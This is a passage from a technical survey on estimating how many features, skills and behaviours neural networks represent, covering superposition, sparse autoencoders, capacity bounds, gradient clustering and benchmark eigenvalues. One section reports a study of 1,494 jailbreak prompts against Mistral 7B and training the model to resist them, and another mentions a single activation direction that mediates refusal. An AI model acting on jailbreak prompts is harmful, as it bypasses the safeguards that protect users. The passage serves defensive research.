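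The squared singular values are proportional to $i^{-2\alpha}$, so their sum stays finite as the table grows only if the exponent $\alpha$ is greater than 1/2. In that case, any given relative error can be reached with a fixed rank, however large the table is. When $\alpha$ is less than 1/2, the required rank grows in proportion to the table's size.

But 0.536 is only just above the threshold, so the fixed rank can be very large. If the power law continued indefinitely, capturing half of the total squared size would take about 8,600 dimensions, and capturing 90% would take about 40 trillion. "Low rank" here means low compared with the size of a table of all possible texts. Approximations of much lower rank can still predict well, because squared error in the logits is a strict standard. Golowich and colleagues measured the error in the predicted probabilities instead, and found that it fell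 steadily as they raised the rank from 5 to 500.

They also used this structure to generate a continuation of one prompt by querying the model only on unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. To do this, they wrote the prompt's row as a weighted sum of the other prompts' rows. Over the first 15 tokens, this method matched the model's real predictions more closely than an earlier checkpoint of the same model did.

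The number of features can be larger or smaller than any of these ranks. If each history corresponds to a vector of $r$ numbers, and the logits are linear functions of that vector, the vector can still hold more than $r$ features along overlapping directions, just as an activation vector can. There can also be fewer features than the rank, because logits after a long continuation are nonlinear functions of the features in the history, and a single feature can produce many dimensions, as the angle with five harmonics did.

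### Evidence for strong superposition

The most direct evidence that language models represent more features than they have dimensions comes from the vocabulary. The smallest GPT-2 model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 768, or about 65 tokens per dimension. If we count "the next token is X" as a feature for every token X, the last layer has to represent far more features than it has dimensions unless it ignores most of the vocabulary.

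In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to compare two regimes. In weak superposition, the network represents only the most common features, without overlap, and drops the others. In strong superposition, it represents nearly all features along overlapping directions. They moved the network between the regimes by adjusting weight decay, with low weight decay producing strong superposition.

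Increasing the width $m$ reduces the loss at different rates in the two regimes. In weak superposition, the loss comes from features the network drops. If the $i$th most common feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-a}$, with $a$ above 1, the loss falls as $m^{-(a-1)}$. In strong superposition, the loss comes from interference between feature directions. The average squared cosine between many evenly spread directions is about $1/m$, so the loss falls roughly as $1/m$ unless the frequencies are very uneven.

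Liu and colleagues then examined the unembedding matrices of four model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The lengths of the token rows indicated that the models were not dropping rare tokens, and the average squared cosine between rows fell roughly as $1/m$. The loss, minus a part that doesn't depend on model size, fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$. Token frequencies have $a$ close to 1, so under weak superposition the loss would barely improve with width.

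The overlaps are weak evidence on their own, because the rows of an untrained model would show the same pattern. The loss exponent is stronger evidence, but wider models are usually deeper as well, and other theories of scaling also predict power laws. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from processing in the layers, which their toy model leaves out. They also call treating tokens as features a "naive mapping".

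Lombardo and colleagues' layer-by-layer results are weaker evidence, although they interpret the results in terms of superposition. A trained linear map could predict the eventual token from early layers, but the model's own unembedding matrix mostly could not. This shows that early layers hold the information along different directions from the last layer, but not that those directions overlap or outnumber the dimensions.

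The vocabulary is still strong evidence that a language model represents more features than it has dimensions, because the model can give almost any token the highest probability in a suitable context. To do so, it only has to give that token a higher logit than the others. It doesn't need an accurate linear readout of every token, which 768 dimensions couldn't provide for 50,257 tokens. Liu and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary size may be a lower bound on the number of independent things a language model has to represent, since it leaves out everything more abstract than a token. Sparse autoencoders also suggest that the number is large, since they find millions of active latents in a single layer.

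## Counts from sparse dictionaries, higher moments and capacity bounds

Counting more features than a layer has dimensions requires a statistic that can exceed the layer's width. Two options are an estimate based on the fourth moments of the activations and the number of active latents in a sparse autoencoder. Theorems about how much a layer of a given width can store or compute provide a rough check on these counts, but their constants leave a very wide margin.

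### Fourth moments

A covariance averages products of two coordinates of the activation vector, and a fourth moment averages products of four. Subtracting the value that Gaussian data with the same covariance would have leaves the fourth cumulant. Suppose the activations have mean zero and the features are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The cumulants of the features then add up:

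$$K = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa_i\,(w_i \otimes w_i)(w_i \otimes w_i)^\top.$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is the fourth cumulant of feature $i$'s value, and $w_i \otimes w_i$ is the list of all $m^2$ products of two entries of $w_i$. The matrix $K$ is therefore $m^2 \times m^2$.

This is the covariance formula for uncorrelated features, with $w_i \otimes w_i$ in place of $w_i$. The product of entries 1 and 2 of $w_i$ equals that of entries 2 and 1, so $w_i \otimes w_i$ has at most $m(m+1)/2$ distinct entries. Up to that many of these longer vectors can be linearly independent, compared with $m$ of the $w_i$. For almost any set of directions, the rank of $K$ is therefore $n$ if $n$ is at most $m(m+1)/2$ and no $\kappa_i$ is zero. At width 4,096 the limit is about 8.4 million features. An on-off feature has zero $\kappa_i$ only if it is active on about 21% or 79% of inputs, so $\kappa_i$ is nonzero for rare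 on-off features.

In the plane, where two, three and five features had the same covariance, the limit is three. Two perpendicular features with cumulant $\kappa$ give $K$ two non-zero eigenvalues, both $\kappa$. Three features at 120° give $1.5\kappa$, $0.75\kappa$ and $0.75\kappa$, so the rank correctly rises to three. Five features in a pentagon, each with 0.6 times that cumulant, give the same three eigenvalues. The cumulants have almost exactly this ratio if each of the three features is active on 0.5% of inputs and each of the five on 0.3%, at equal strength. The covariances then nearly match as well. Higher cumulants raise the limit slowly, to four features in the plane for the sixth cumulant and five for the eighth.

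Features in opposite directions are a more practical problem, because $w$ and $-w$ give the same $w \otimes w$. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored features in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity. If a layer of width $m$ holds $2m$ features this way, $K$ has rank $m$, so the fourth moments give a count of $m$, as the covariance does.

In signal processing, recovering more independent sources than there are sensors is called overcomplete independent component analysis. De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso (2007) give an algorithm that starts from the matrix $K$. It suits a handful of sensors better than a language model. At width 4,096, even after merging the repeated products, $K$ has about 70 trillion entries and would fill 280 terabytes at four bytes each. Projecting the activations onto 100 random directions would shrink $K$ to 5,050 by 5,050, but it would also cap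 the count at 5,050.

The number of inputs matters too. If a feature adds 1 along a known direction on one input in 10,000, and everything else in the layer adds Gaussian noise of variance 1, the feature's fourth cumulant is about 0.0001. The sampling error of the estimate is about $\sqrt{24/N}$ for $N$ inputs, which falls to 0.0001 at 2.4 billion inputs. The variance the feature adds equals its own sampling error at 200 million inputs. If the feature adds 3 instead of 1, these thresholds fall to about 370,000 inputs for the fourth cumulant and 2.5 million for the variance. Fourth moments are thus better for strong, rare features and worse for weak ones. Finding an unknown direction takes more data in either case.

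Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. Correlated features add cross terms to $K$, so its rank no longer equals the number of features. Neural network researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders instead.

### What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a list of latent values $z$ and then rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + b), \qquad \hat h = Vz.$$

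The columns of $V$ are the dictionary's directions, and there are usually several times more directions than dimensions. Training minimises $|h - \hat h|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which favours using few latents and keeping their values small.

The penalty lets the method distinguish cases that have the same covariance. Suppose one of five features in a pentagon is active with value 1. A dictionary with the five correct directions can rebuild the activation from a single latent, at a penalty of $\lambda$. A dictionary with the two axes and their negatives can also rebuild it exactly, but a feature at 72° to the first axis needs latent values of 0.31 and 0.95, for a penalty of $1.26\lambda$. The correct directions therefore have the lower loss.

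However, the loss does not penalize the number of latents. Two identical latents at half strength incur the same loss as one at full strength, as do two that activate on different inputs. Training can therefore find the right directions and still assign several latents to one feature.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made an early proposal for counting features with sparse dictionaries in Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features recovered almost all the true directions. Since the dictionary's size did not have to match the number of features, they looked for signs that it was large enough.

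The first sign was dead latents, which never activate. On the artificial data, these almost never appeared until the dictionary had more latents than there were features. The second was a range of sparsity penalties over which both parts of the loss hardly changed, which appeared only if the dictionary was large enough. The third was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, measured by finding the direction in the larger dictionary most similar to each latent in the smaller one and averaging those similarities. The reasoning was that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so agreement should peak when the smaller dictionary has the correct size.

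That reasoning has a gap, because a dictionary that is too small may learn the most common features exactly and none of the others. It would then agree with every larger dictionary despite missing most of the features.

The signs were also hard to interpret on a real network. Conjecture applied them to a language model of width 256 and found no dead latents even in its largest dictionaries, which suggested more than 100,000 features. But the dictionaries matched each other poorly, and the loss curves did not indicate a clear size. Conjecture called this "very weak, tentative evidence". One of the report's writers later regretted giving a number because many readers took it too seriously. The same writer strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not been trained for long enough.

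Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet show that dead latents are a poor signal to stop enlarging a dictionary. The middle-sized dictionary had many dead latents, yet the largest had over four times as many active ones. So latents can die during training even when there is more to find. Some apparently dead latents may also respond to things too rare to appear in the sample.

### Effective features

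Bereska and colleagues give each latent a weight, so they don't have to decide which latents are dead. They add up the activation of latent $i$ over all inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives a share $p_i$. The number of effective features, $F$, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares. This is the effective-rank formula with latents in place of eigenvalues, so $F$ can take any value up to the size of the dictionary. They measure superposition by the ratio $F/m$ and say that a layer is in superposition if this ratio exceeds one.

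Like the effective rank, $F$ gives rare features little weight. In the earlier layer, 100 features are active on half of the inputs and 1,000 are active on one input in 10,000, all equally strong. With a perfect dictionary, which has one latent for each feature, $F$ is 101.9. The thousand rare features add about 2 to $F$, compared with 3.6 to the effective rank of the covariance. Bereska and colleagues regard this as a strength, because common features matter more than rare ones. They interpret $F$ as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. But keeping all 1,100 features free of interference along fixed directions takes 1,100 dimensions. If a layer of width 500 represented them, the ratio of $F$ to width would be 0.2, which would wrongly indicate no superposition.

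The main test of the measure used 100 toy networks, each with 20 features, five dimensions and a different level of sparsity. Bereska and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 40 latents on each network's activations and compared the result with a reference value calculated from the network's weights. The correlation was 0.94, which is good evidence that the autoencoder preserves the ordering of the networks. It is weaker evidence that the estimates themselves are accurate, because the reference was another measure of superposition rather than a known count. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were always half the true value would still have a correlation of 1.

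They also checked whether the count levels off as the dictionary grows. Their network had 64 hidden units and learned three small tasks, each requiring it to decide whether a set of four bits contained an odd number of ones. They trained dictionaries from half to 16 times the network's width. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off, though a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. At 0.01, the count kept rising over the whole range. So whether the count levels off, and at what value, depends on the penalty the analyst chooses.

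Some of the most convincing results come from networks that run simple algorithms. Bereska and colleagues compressed a transformer whose weights implement a sequence-reversal program in 45 dimensions into fewer and fewer dimensions. Both this transformer and one trained from scratch had about 12 effective features. When the networks were compressed below 12 dimensions, the count fell in step with the width, and the networks then stopped working. $F$ was therefore close to the number of dimensions the task needed. However, the features in such a network are active on most inputs, so there is little superposition to measure.

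Bereska and colleagues used existing dictionaries with 32,768 latents per layer for Pythia-70M, a language model of width 512. About 21,000 latents were active in the second feedforward layer. The paper gives that layer's effective number of features, $F$, as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, which are 11 and 20 times the width. Either figure would imply a lot of superposition. Bereska and colleagues advise against reading $F$ as a literal count and recommend using it to compare networks measured with identical settings.

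They also tried to use eigenvalues to find latents that always activate together, since these probably describe a single feature. They gave up, arguing that a covariance matrix has rank at most $m$ even when the dictionary is much larger. This is true of the activations and of any linear function of them, but the ReLU in the encoder removes the limit for latents. For example, in the one-dimensional layer with $h = f_1 - f_2$, the latents $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ have a covariance of rank two. Eigenvalues of the latent covariance could therefore help to find duplicates, although they would describe the dictionary rather than the layer.

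### How the dictionary's size affects the count

Researchers choose the size of a sparse dictionary, so that size does not measure how many features the model has. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI chose 16 million latents for GPT-4 in 2024, and Templeton and colleagues chose up to 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet.

This is easy to overlook when nearly all of the latents are active. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained dictionaries on two models of gene activity in single cells, Geneformer (18 layers of width 1,152) and scGPT (12 layers of width 512). Each dictionary had four latents per dimension and allowed 32 latents to be active at once. In total, 82,525 of Geneformer's 82,944 latents were active, and Kendiukhov concludes that the model represents at least that many biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, or more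 than 70 per dimension.

That total is the sum over all 18 layers. The average per layer is 4,585, or 3.98 per dimension. For scGPT, the average is 3.99 per dimension. Both are just below four because each dictionary had four latents per dimension and fewer than 1% of the latents were dead. A dictionary with eight latents per dimension might well have given a number close to eight.

Kendiukhov also reports that singular value decomposition misses 99.8% of Geneformer's latents. The test compared each latent's direction with the top 50 singular directions of its layer and counted a cosine above 0.7 as a match. Only 189 latents matched in total, but few could have. A singular direction can have a cosine above 0.7 with at most two mutually perpendicular directions, and the latents were close to perpendicular on average. At most about 100 of the 4,608 latents in a layer could therefore have matched,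 so the test was nearly certain to miss about 98% or more of them. Singular directions can also fail to match a layer's features without superposition, for instance when features are correlated or have equal variances.

The same study has better evidence that the latents mean something. Among those that matched no singular direction, 52.5% responded most to genes that biologists already group together, compared with 14.3% of those that did match. Kendiukhov also set 50 well-understood latents to zero, one at a time, and the model's output usually changed more for the related genes than for others, by a median factor of 2.4. These results support treating many of the latents as real features, but they do not support the total count.

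Larger dictionaries also tend to split features. For example, several latents for different breeds may replace a single latent for dogs. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents. Splitting also affects the number of effective features, $F$, which doubles if every latent splits into two that are used equally. Whether the breeds were separate features all along depends on the definition of a feature, which the dictionary cannot determine.

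### Latents that find nothing new

Curved features may cause the opposite error, in which a dictionary's latents far outnumber the features they cover. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of allocating latents to features. Suppose the $j$th most common feature is active on a share of inputs proportional to $j^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If every feature is a simple on-off property, one latent is enough for each, and covering the most common features first gives the lowest loss. A dictionary with ten times as many latents then covers ten times as many features.

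Suppose instead that the most common feature is a curve, and that $q$ latents spread along it leave an error proportional to $q^{-\beta}$. Another latent on the curve reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $q^{-(1+\beta)}$. Using it for a new feature, the $j$th, reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $j^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best allocation these gains are equal, so

$$j \propto q^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

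If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the exponent is below one, and the curve takes up a larger share of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, when the number of latents on the curve grows tenfold, the number of features found grows only 6.8-fold. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

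Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real dictionaries, because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of the curves. One reason for optimism, they say, is that extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss when points varied in distance from the origin as well as position on the curve. Real features may well vary in strength like this, in which case curves would absorb few latents.

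### Dictionaries with little to learn from

Active latents can be counted as features that a network learned only if dictionaries do clearly worse when there is nothing to learn. Two controls suggest that they often don't. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), as described by Shi and colleagues, constrained autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that ordinary autoencoders had broadly similar quality scores on random and trained transformers, at several model sizes and layers.

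The latents of a trained model may still be meaningful despite these two results. A random transformer's activations carry much of the structure of the real text it processes, just as a random image network's activations reflect the spectrum of photographs. But a high score cannot show that a latent reflects something the model learned, so a count of high-scoring latents cannot show how many features the model learned. Tests that change a latent's value and measure the effect on the output provide stronger evidence, but only for one latent at a time.

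### How many features a layer can store

Theory might at least rule out some feature counts. Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for a linear readout to recover the value of each of $n$ features to within $\epsilon$, on every input where at most $k$ features are active and their values lie between −1 and 1. A width proportional to $k^2 \ln n$ is enough.

The construction is simple. Give each feature a random direction with entries $\pm 1/\sqrt m$, and read it out along the same direction. If no two directions have an inner product above $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ active features together disturb any readout by less than $\epsilon$. Such a set of directions exists as long as

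$$n < \exp\left(\frac{m\,\epsilon^2}{4k^2}\right).$$

At width 4,096 with an error of 0.5, which is just enough to tell "on" from "off", the right-hand side is $\exp(256/k^2)$. That allows about 2 trillion features if three are active at a time, 28,000 if five are, and 13 if ten are. The last figure is not an upper limit, because the layer has room for 4,096 perpendicular directions, which do not interfere with one another.

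The formula is conservative because it covers the worst case, in which every active feature shifts a readout in the same direction. Typical inputs cause much less interference. With 32 active features of value 1 in random directions, the formula guarantees only one feature. But the typical interference at this width has a standard deviation of only 0.09, so an error of 0.5 would be more than five standard deviations. Even with a million features, only about 1.5% of inputs would cause an error that large in any of them.

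Garg and colleagues also prove an actual ceiling. Consider the table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. Its diagonal entries have to be close to 1, and its rank is at most $m$. A table like this can't have only small entries off the diagonal unless its rank is fairly high, so in a narrow layer, any large group of features contains a pair that interfere. It follows that some readout picks up interference from at least $2k$ features. At least $k$ of these push it in the same direction, and an input that activates those $k$ makes the error too large. The width therefore has to be at least proportional to

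$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac nk.$$

Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to each readout hardly changes this. Decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations need a width proportional only to $k \ln(n/k)$.

The proof doesn't specify the constant in the ceiling, so the ceiling can't be calculated for width 4,096. The constant multiplies the exponent, so its value can greatly change the result. For five active features, doubling the exponent in the guarantee would raise the guaranteed count from 28,000 to 784 million.

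In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) tries to estimate how many directions a language model can represent, given a limit on the overlap between any two. Guha sets the limit from overlap between directions in the model, using the mean plus two standard deviations of the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. For Llama 2 7B, which has width 4,096, the limit is 0.0645. A standard formula for how many random directions fit with no two exceeding this limit gives 8 with the best proven constant, and 277 with a constant fitted to simulations. Because the model has 32,000 tokens, Guha concludes that training packs directions more tightly than chance, and fits new formulas to directions optimised to avoid each other. One with four fitted constants gives 40 million. A simpler one with a single constant fits the same simulations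 almost as well, but gives 2.2 billion.

The conclusion about training doesn't follow. The formulas limit the largest overlap among all pairs, while the measured 0.0645 is a threshold that a few per cent of pairs exceed. By the same measure, 32,000 random directions at this width would score only about 0.03 and pass easily. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable and suggests using them to compare models.

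### How many features a layer can compute

Storing features is easier than computing with them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study layers that take many on-off features as input and compute new ones, such as "both A and B" for many pairs. They show that a network of width $m$ can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ such features. At width 4,096, $m^2/\log m$ is 1.4 million with base-2 logarithms and 2.0 million with natural logarithms.

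The proof counts the bits needed to store the network's parameters. A network that can carry out any of $T$ different tasks, depending only on its parameters, needs at least $\log_2 T$ bits, because two tasks can't share the same parameter settings. Adler and Shavit consider, among others, the tasks of outputting the same $n$ features in different orders. Each of the $n!$ orders is a separate task, so the network needs at least $\log_2 n!$ bits, which is roughly $n \log_2 n$. A weaker version of this bound holds if the network may make mistakes on some inputs.

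Counting the bits directly shows how much the constants matter. A single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with 16 bits per weight holds 268 million bits, enough to specify any ordering of about 12 million features. A transformer layer of that width typically has about 12 times as many weights, which raises the limit to about 126 million features.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the upper bound when at most two inputs are active. Each output is assigned a random set of neurons, and both of its inputs feed into that set. Subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU leaves those neurons active only if both inputs are on, and later steps remove the interference from overlapping sets. The network needs on the order of $\sqrt n \log n$ neurons for $n$ outputs. Ignoring constants, 4,096 neurons are enough for 65,536 outputs, or 16 outputs per neuron.

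| Bound at width 4,096 | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed linear readout, 3 active features | 2 trillion |
| Guaranteed linear readout, 5 active features | 28,000 |
| Guaranteed linear readout, 10 active features | 13 |
| Directions with overlap below 0.0645, random, proven constant | 8 |
| Directions with overlap below 0.0645, random, fitted constant | 277 |
| Directions with overlap below 0.0645, optimised, four fitted constants | 40 million |
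| Directions with overlap below 0.0645, optimised, one fitted constant | 2.2 billion |
| Computed features, $m^2/\log m$ | 1.4 to 2.0 million |
| Computed features, bits in one 16-bit matrix | 12 million |
| Computed features, bits in a typical transformer layer | 126 million |

The 11.7 million active latents in Claude 3 Sonnet don't conflict with the limit on computation. Anthropic has not published the model's width, and a layer may hold features that earlier layers computed. Also, the limit applies to networks that could be set to perform any task in a large family. A trained network only has to compute one set of features, and if these are related in regular ways, far fewer bits may be enough to specify them.

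## Counting capabilities and behaviours

People who test AI systems for safety want to know what a model can do (its capabilities, or skills), such as solve integrals or write malware, and what it tends to do (its behaviours), such as refuse a request or flatter the user. They rarely need a count of features. Researchers have also tried eigenvalue methods on capabilities and behaviours, which are larger units than features. They have used three different matrices, which are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is similar.

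| Rows | Columns | A large eigenvalue means that | The count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | One model's activations | the texts differ a lot along one direction | directions in which activations vary |
| Predicted tokens | Gradients of one model's loss | many predictions depend on the weights in a similar way | groups of similar predictions |
| Models | Benchmark scores | the models differ a lot on one mix of benchmarks | ways in which the models' scores differ |

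### Skills from activations

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* that human-written lists of skills may not match how a model organises its work, so they look for skills in the activations. They ran 50,000 worked solutions to maths problems through a model and joined the activations of all its layers into one vector per token. They averaged these vectors over each solution and computed the eigenvectors of the covariance. Each eigenvector has a different kind of solution at each end, so they count it as two skills. To name the skills, they showed GPT-5 the most extreme solutions at both ends. In Llama 3 8B, the first eigenvector ran from symbolic calculus to conceptual reasoning about discrete structures such as graphs.

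The paper derives 20 skills from ten eigenvectors, but its main text gives no eigenvalue rule for stopping at ten. The labels also overlap. In a second model, Qwen2.5-3B, elementary numerical calculation appears at one end of both the second and the fourth eigenvector. One skill can contribute to several perpendicular directions, so Kang and colleagues' argument that perpendicularity rules out redundancy by construction holds for the directions but not for the skills.

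Qwen2.5-3B scored 60.75% on a set of maths problems after training on 10,000 solutions chosen along its most promising direction, compared with 50% after training on 10,000 random ones. This is good evidence that the direction matters for training, but little evidence of how many skills there are, because the result would be just as likely if the solutions also differed in hundreds of smaller ways.

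There is no reason to expect one eigenvalue per behaviour. Suppose $k$ uncorrelated behaviours, with variances $v_1$ to $v_k$, all move the activations along the same direction $u$ of length one. Together they add

$$(v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_k)\,uu^\top$$

to the covariance, which is a single eigenvalue. Refusal may be a case of this. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates it in language models, although models refuse many unrelated kinds of request.

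One behaviour can also use many directions. Writing a proof involves choosing notation, splitting the problem into cases and checking steps, and each of these can add its own eigenvalue if they vary separately from one proof to the next. The mismatch between the number of behaviours and the number of eigenvalues can be much larger when behaviours depend on combinations of features. Ten independent on-off features have 1,024 combinations, and later layers could respond differently to each, but the features produce only ten eigenvalues if they lie along ten separate directions.

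Kang and colleagues also studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They collected 1,494 jailbreaks from 32 papers and recorded Mistral 7B's activations at the last token of each. When they plotted the activations along the top two eigenvectors, prompts from different papers overlapped heavily, which they interpret as shared behaviour. The plot is a weak test of this, because prompts that overlap in two dimensions could separate along other eigenvectors, and even the top 25 explained only 73% of the variance.

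Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained the model to resist attacks, using 100 prompts spread widely over those 25 dimensions, and it then refused 498 of 2,000 test attacks, compared with 461 when they used 100 random prompts. Some of the variety in the attacks' wording was therefore probably redundant for training, but the gain is modest and doesn't show how many kinds of attack there are.

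### Clusters of gradients

Language models improve smoothly on average as they grow, yet some abilities seem to appear suddenly. To explain both, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, an earlier paper than the one on sparse autoencoder scaling, proposed that models learn indivisible skills, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. Suppose the $k$th most useful quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If a model has learned the first $n$ and each missing one costs the same when needed, the avoidable loss is proportional to

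$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

This is a smooth power law even though the network learns each quantum all at once. The list of quanta is infinite in this model, so we can only estimate how many a particular network has learned.

To look for quanta, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted with a probability of at least 90%. For each token they computed the gradient of the loss, which lists how sensitive the error is to each of the model's roughly 19 million weights. Two predictions that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients. They measured the angle between every pair of gradients and grouped the tokens with spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix.

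Spectral clustering also supplies the number of groups in the ideal case, where examples in different groups have zero similarity and those in the same group are all alike. The normalised similarity matrix then has one eigenvalue of 1 for each group, and the rest are 0. Michaud and colleagues report no such gap between the eigenvalues. They chose 400 clusters by hand for their main examples and tried many other numbers, since they could not know in advance which was right.

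Their own hypothesis makes a gap in the eigenvalues unlikely. On their similarity scale, two perpendicular gradients score 1/2, not zero. If gradients are identical within a group and perpendicular between groups, the eigenvalues after the first are roughly the groups' shares of the sample. If those shares follow a power law, so do the eigenvalues, and the only gap is the final drop to zero, which noise would hide.

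Many of the clusters made sense, such as one containing predictions of the next number in a sequence, although most consisted of predictions of the same token. The cluster sizes were less convincing. On logarithmic axes, size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, while the model's scaling implied −1.08, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they tested the method on a network trained on 500 known tasks, it gave a slope of about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4.

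The loss on most tokens also improved at several model sizes, so if quanta exist, most predictions must use more than one. The clustering can't represent this, because it assigns every token to exactly one cluster.

Later work has mostly looked for skills without relying on a spectral gap. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) made small random changes to a model's weights and measured how each attention head's behaviour varied with the loss on a given token. This gives each token a vector with one entry per head. They linked tokens with similar vectors into a graph and searched it for sets with many links inside and few leading out. They found 510 of these clusters in Pythia-14M, including one for months and seasons and one for asterisks used as multiplication signs, separate from asterisks used for formatting.

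Pythia-14M has only 24 attention heads, so the covariance of these vectors has at most 24 non-zero eigenvalues. The 510 clusters are separate regions within that low-dimensional space, so counting eigenvalues could not have revealed them. About half of the clusters also matched a latent in a sparse autoencoder for a related model, which suggests that many are not just artifacts of the clustering.

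The count of 510 is much less reliable than the clusters themselves. The same procedure found only 241 to 358 clusters in larger Pythia models, which predict text better. But the small model's clusters remained coherent when Gordon and colleagues measured them in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the larger models had probably not lost these patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the vectors may be noisier in larger models, or that responses to more patterns may make the clusters harder to separate.

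Clusters can also come from training history. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) grouped tokens by how their loss changed during training. The plain loss curves revealed only one fairly simple skill, completing multi-token nouns. Splitting each change in loss into contributions from different directions in weight space revealed more skills, including some that improved suddenly while the token's overall loss curve was smooth. The number of skills found depended on how finely the researchers divided the loss.

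Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, returned to quanta but allowed some to depend on others. They identified candidate quanta from successive checkpoints of a transformer that learned to turn numerals into English number names. In a separate experiment with artificial logic tasks, they changed only how often each task appeared. Under one set of frequencies the network learned the simpler tasks first, and under the other it learned most of the complex tasks first, apparently by more direct routes. Two networks with the same abilities may therefore be built from different numbers of reusable skills. Minniti and colleagues also caution that a sudden improvement on a task could reflect one new skill or several learned at once.

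Image classifiers do show a clear gap between large and small eigenvalues, but it reflects output classes rather than skills. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) examined the loss curvature of a ResNet-50 with ten classes and found eight large eigenvalues, ranging from 828.6 down to 20.5, instead of the expected nine. The ninth was close to zero. The calculation used a short run of an approximate method on 128 examples, so it may have missed a large eigenvalue.

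### Differences between models

A benchmark matrix has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and contains no information about the models' internals. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) computed the correlations between benchmarks on several public leaderboards and took the participation ratio of the eigenvalues. On 12 benchmarks and 295 models, the ratio was 2.11. Most of the variation was along a single dimension from weak models to strong ones. The ratio depended on which models were included. It rose to 4.80 among the better half, which differed less in overall strength.

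Wang also gives a rule for counting capability dimensions. With $k$ benchmarks and $n$ models, chance correlations should produce eigenvalues no larger than the noise edge, $(1+\sqrt{k/n})^2$. Each eigenvalue above this edge indicates a separate way the models differ, so the count of these eigenvalues is a lower bound on the number of capability dimensions.

This lower bound can't be large, whatever the models are like, because the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to $k$ and so only a few can exceed the edge. For 12 benchmarks and 148 models, the edge is 1.65, and at most seven eigenvalues can exceed it, because eight would add up to more than 12.

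| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | Models | Participation ratio | Highest possible count above the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM v2, all models | 6 | 458 | 1.88 | 4 |
| Open LLM v2, better half | 6 | 229 | 2.86 | 4 |
| Extended version, all models | 12 | 295 | 2.11 | 8 |
| Extended version, better half | 12 | 148 | 4.80 | 7 |
| LiveBench, all models | 7 | 37 | 2.63 | 3 |
| LiveBench, better half | 7 | 19 | 4.74 | 2 |

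The number of models also limits the count. After centring, the scores of $n$ models span at most $n-1$ dimensions. Two models may differ in many ways, but their scores give only one non-zero eigenvalue. One model gives none, so this method can't count the capabilities of a single model. Wang's theorem states that the true number of dimensions is at most $n-1$, but according to its proof, the true number could be far larger, and $n-1$ limits only what the data can reveal. Three methods of estimating the true number gave results from 6 to 184.

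Even the lower bound depends on scores being linear functions of capabilities. Suppose models differ in a single ability with three equally common levels. Six easy benchmarks separate the lowest level from the other two, and six hard ones separate the highest from the other two. The correlation is 1 within each set of benchmarks and 0.5 between the sets, so the eigenvalues are 9, 3 and ten zeros. With 148 models, both non-zero eigenvalues are above the edge, so the rule counts two capability dimensions when there is only one. Wang checked that a linear formula using the top five components predicts each benchmark's scores well, but this would not detect the problem, because two components predict every score perfectly in the example.

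The same kind of analysis works within one benchmark, with a column for each question. *BenchScope* (2026) compares the participation ratio of each table with the value expected if all the answers were independent, which for $T$ rows and $N$ columns is

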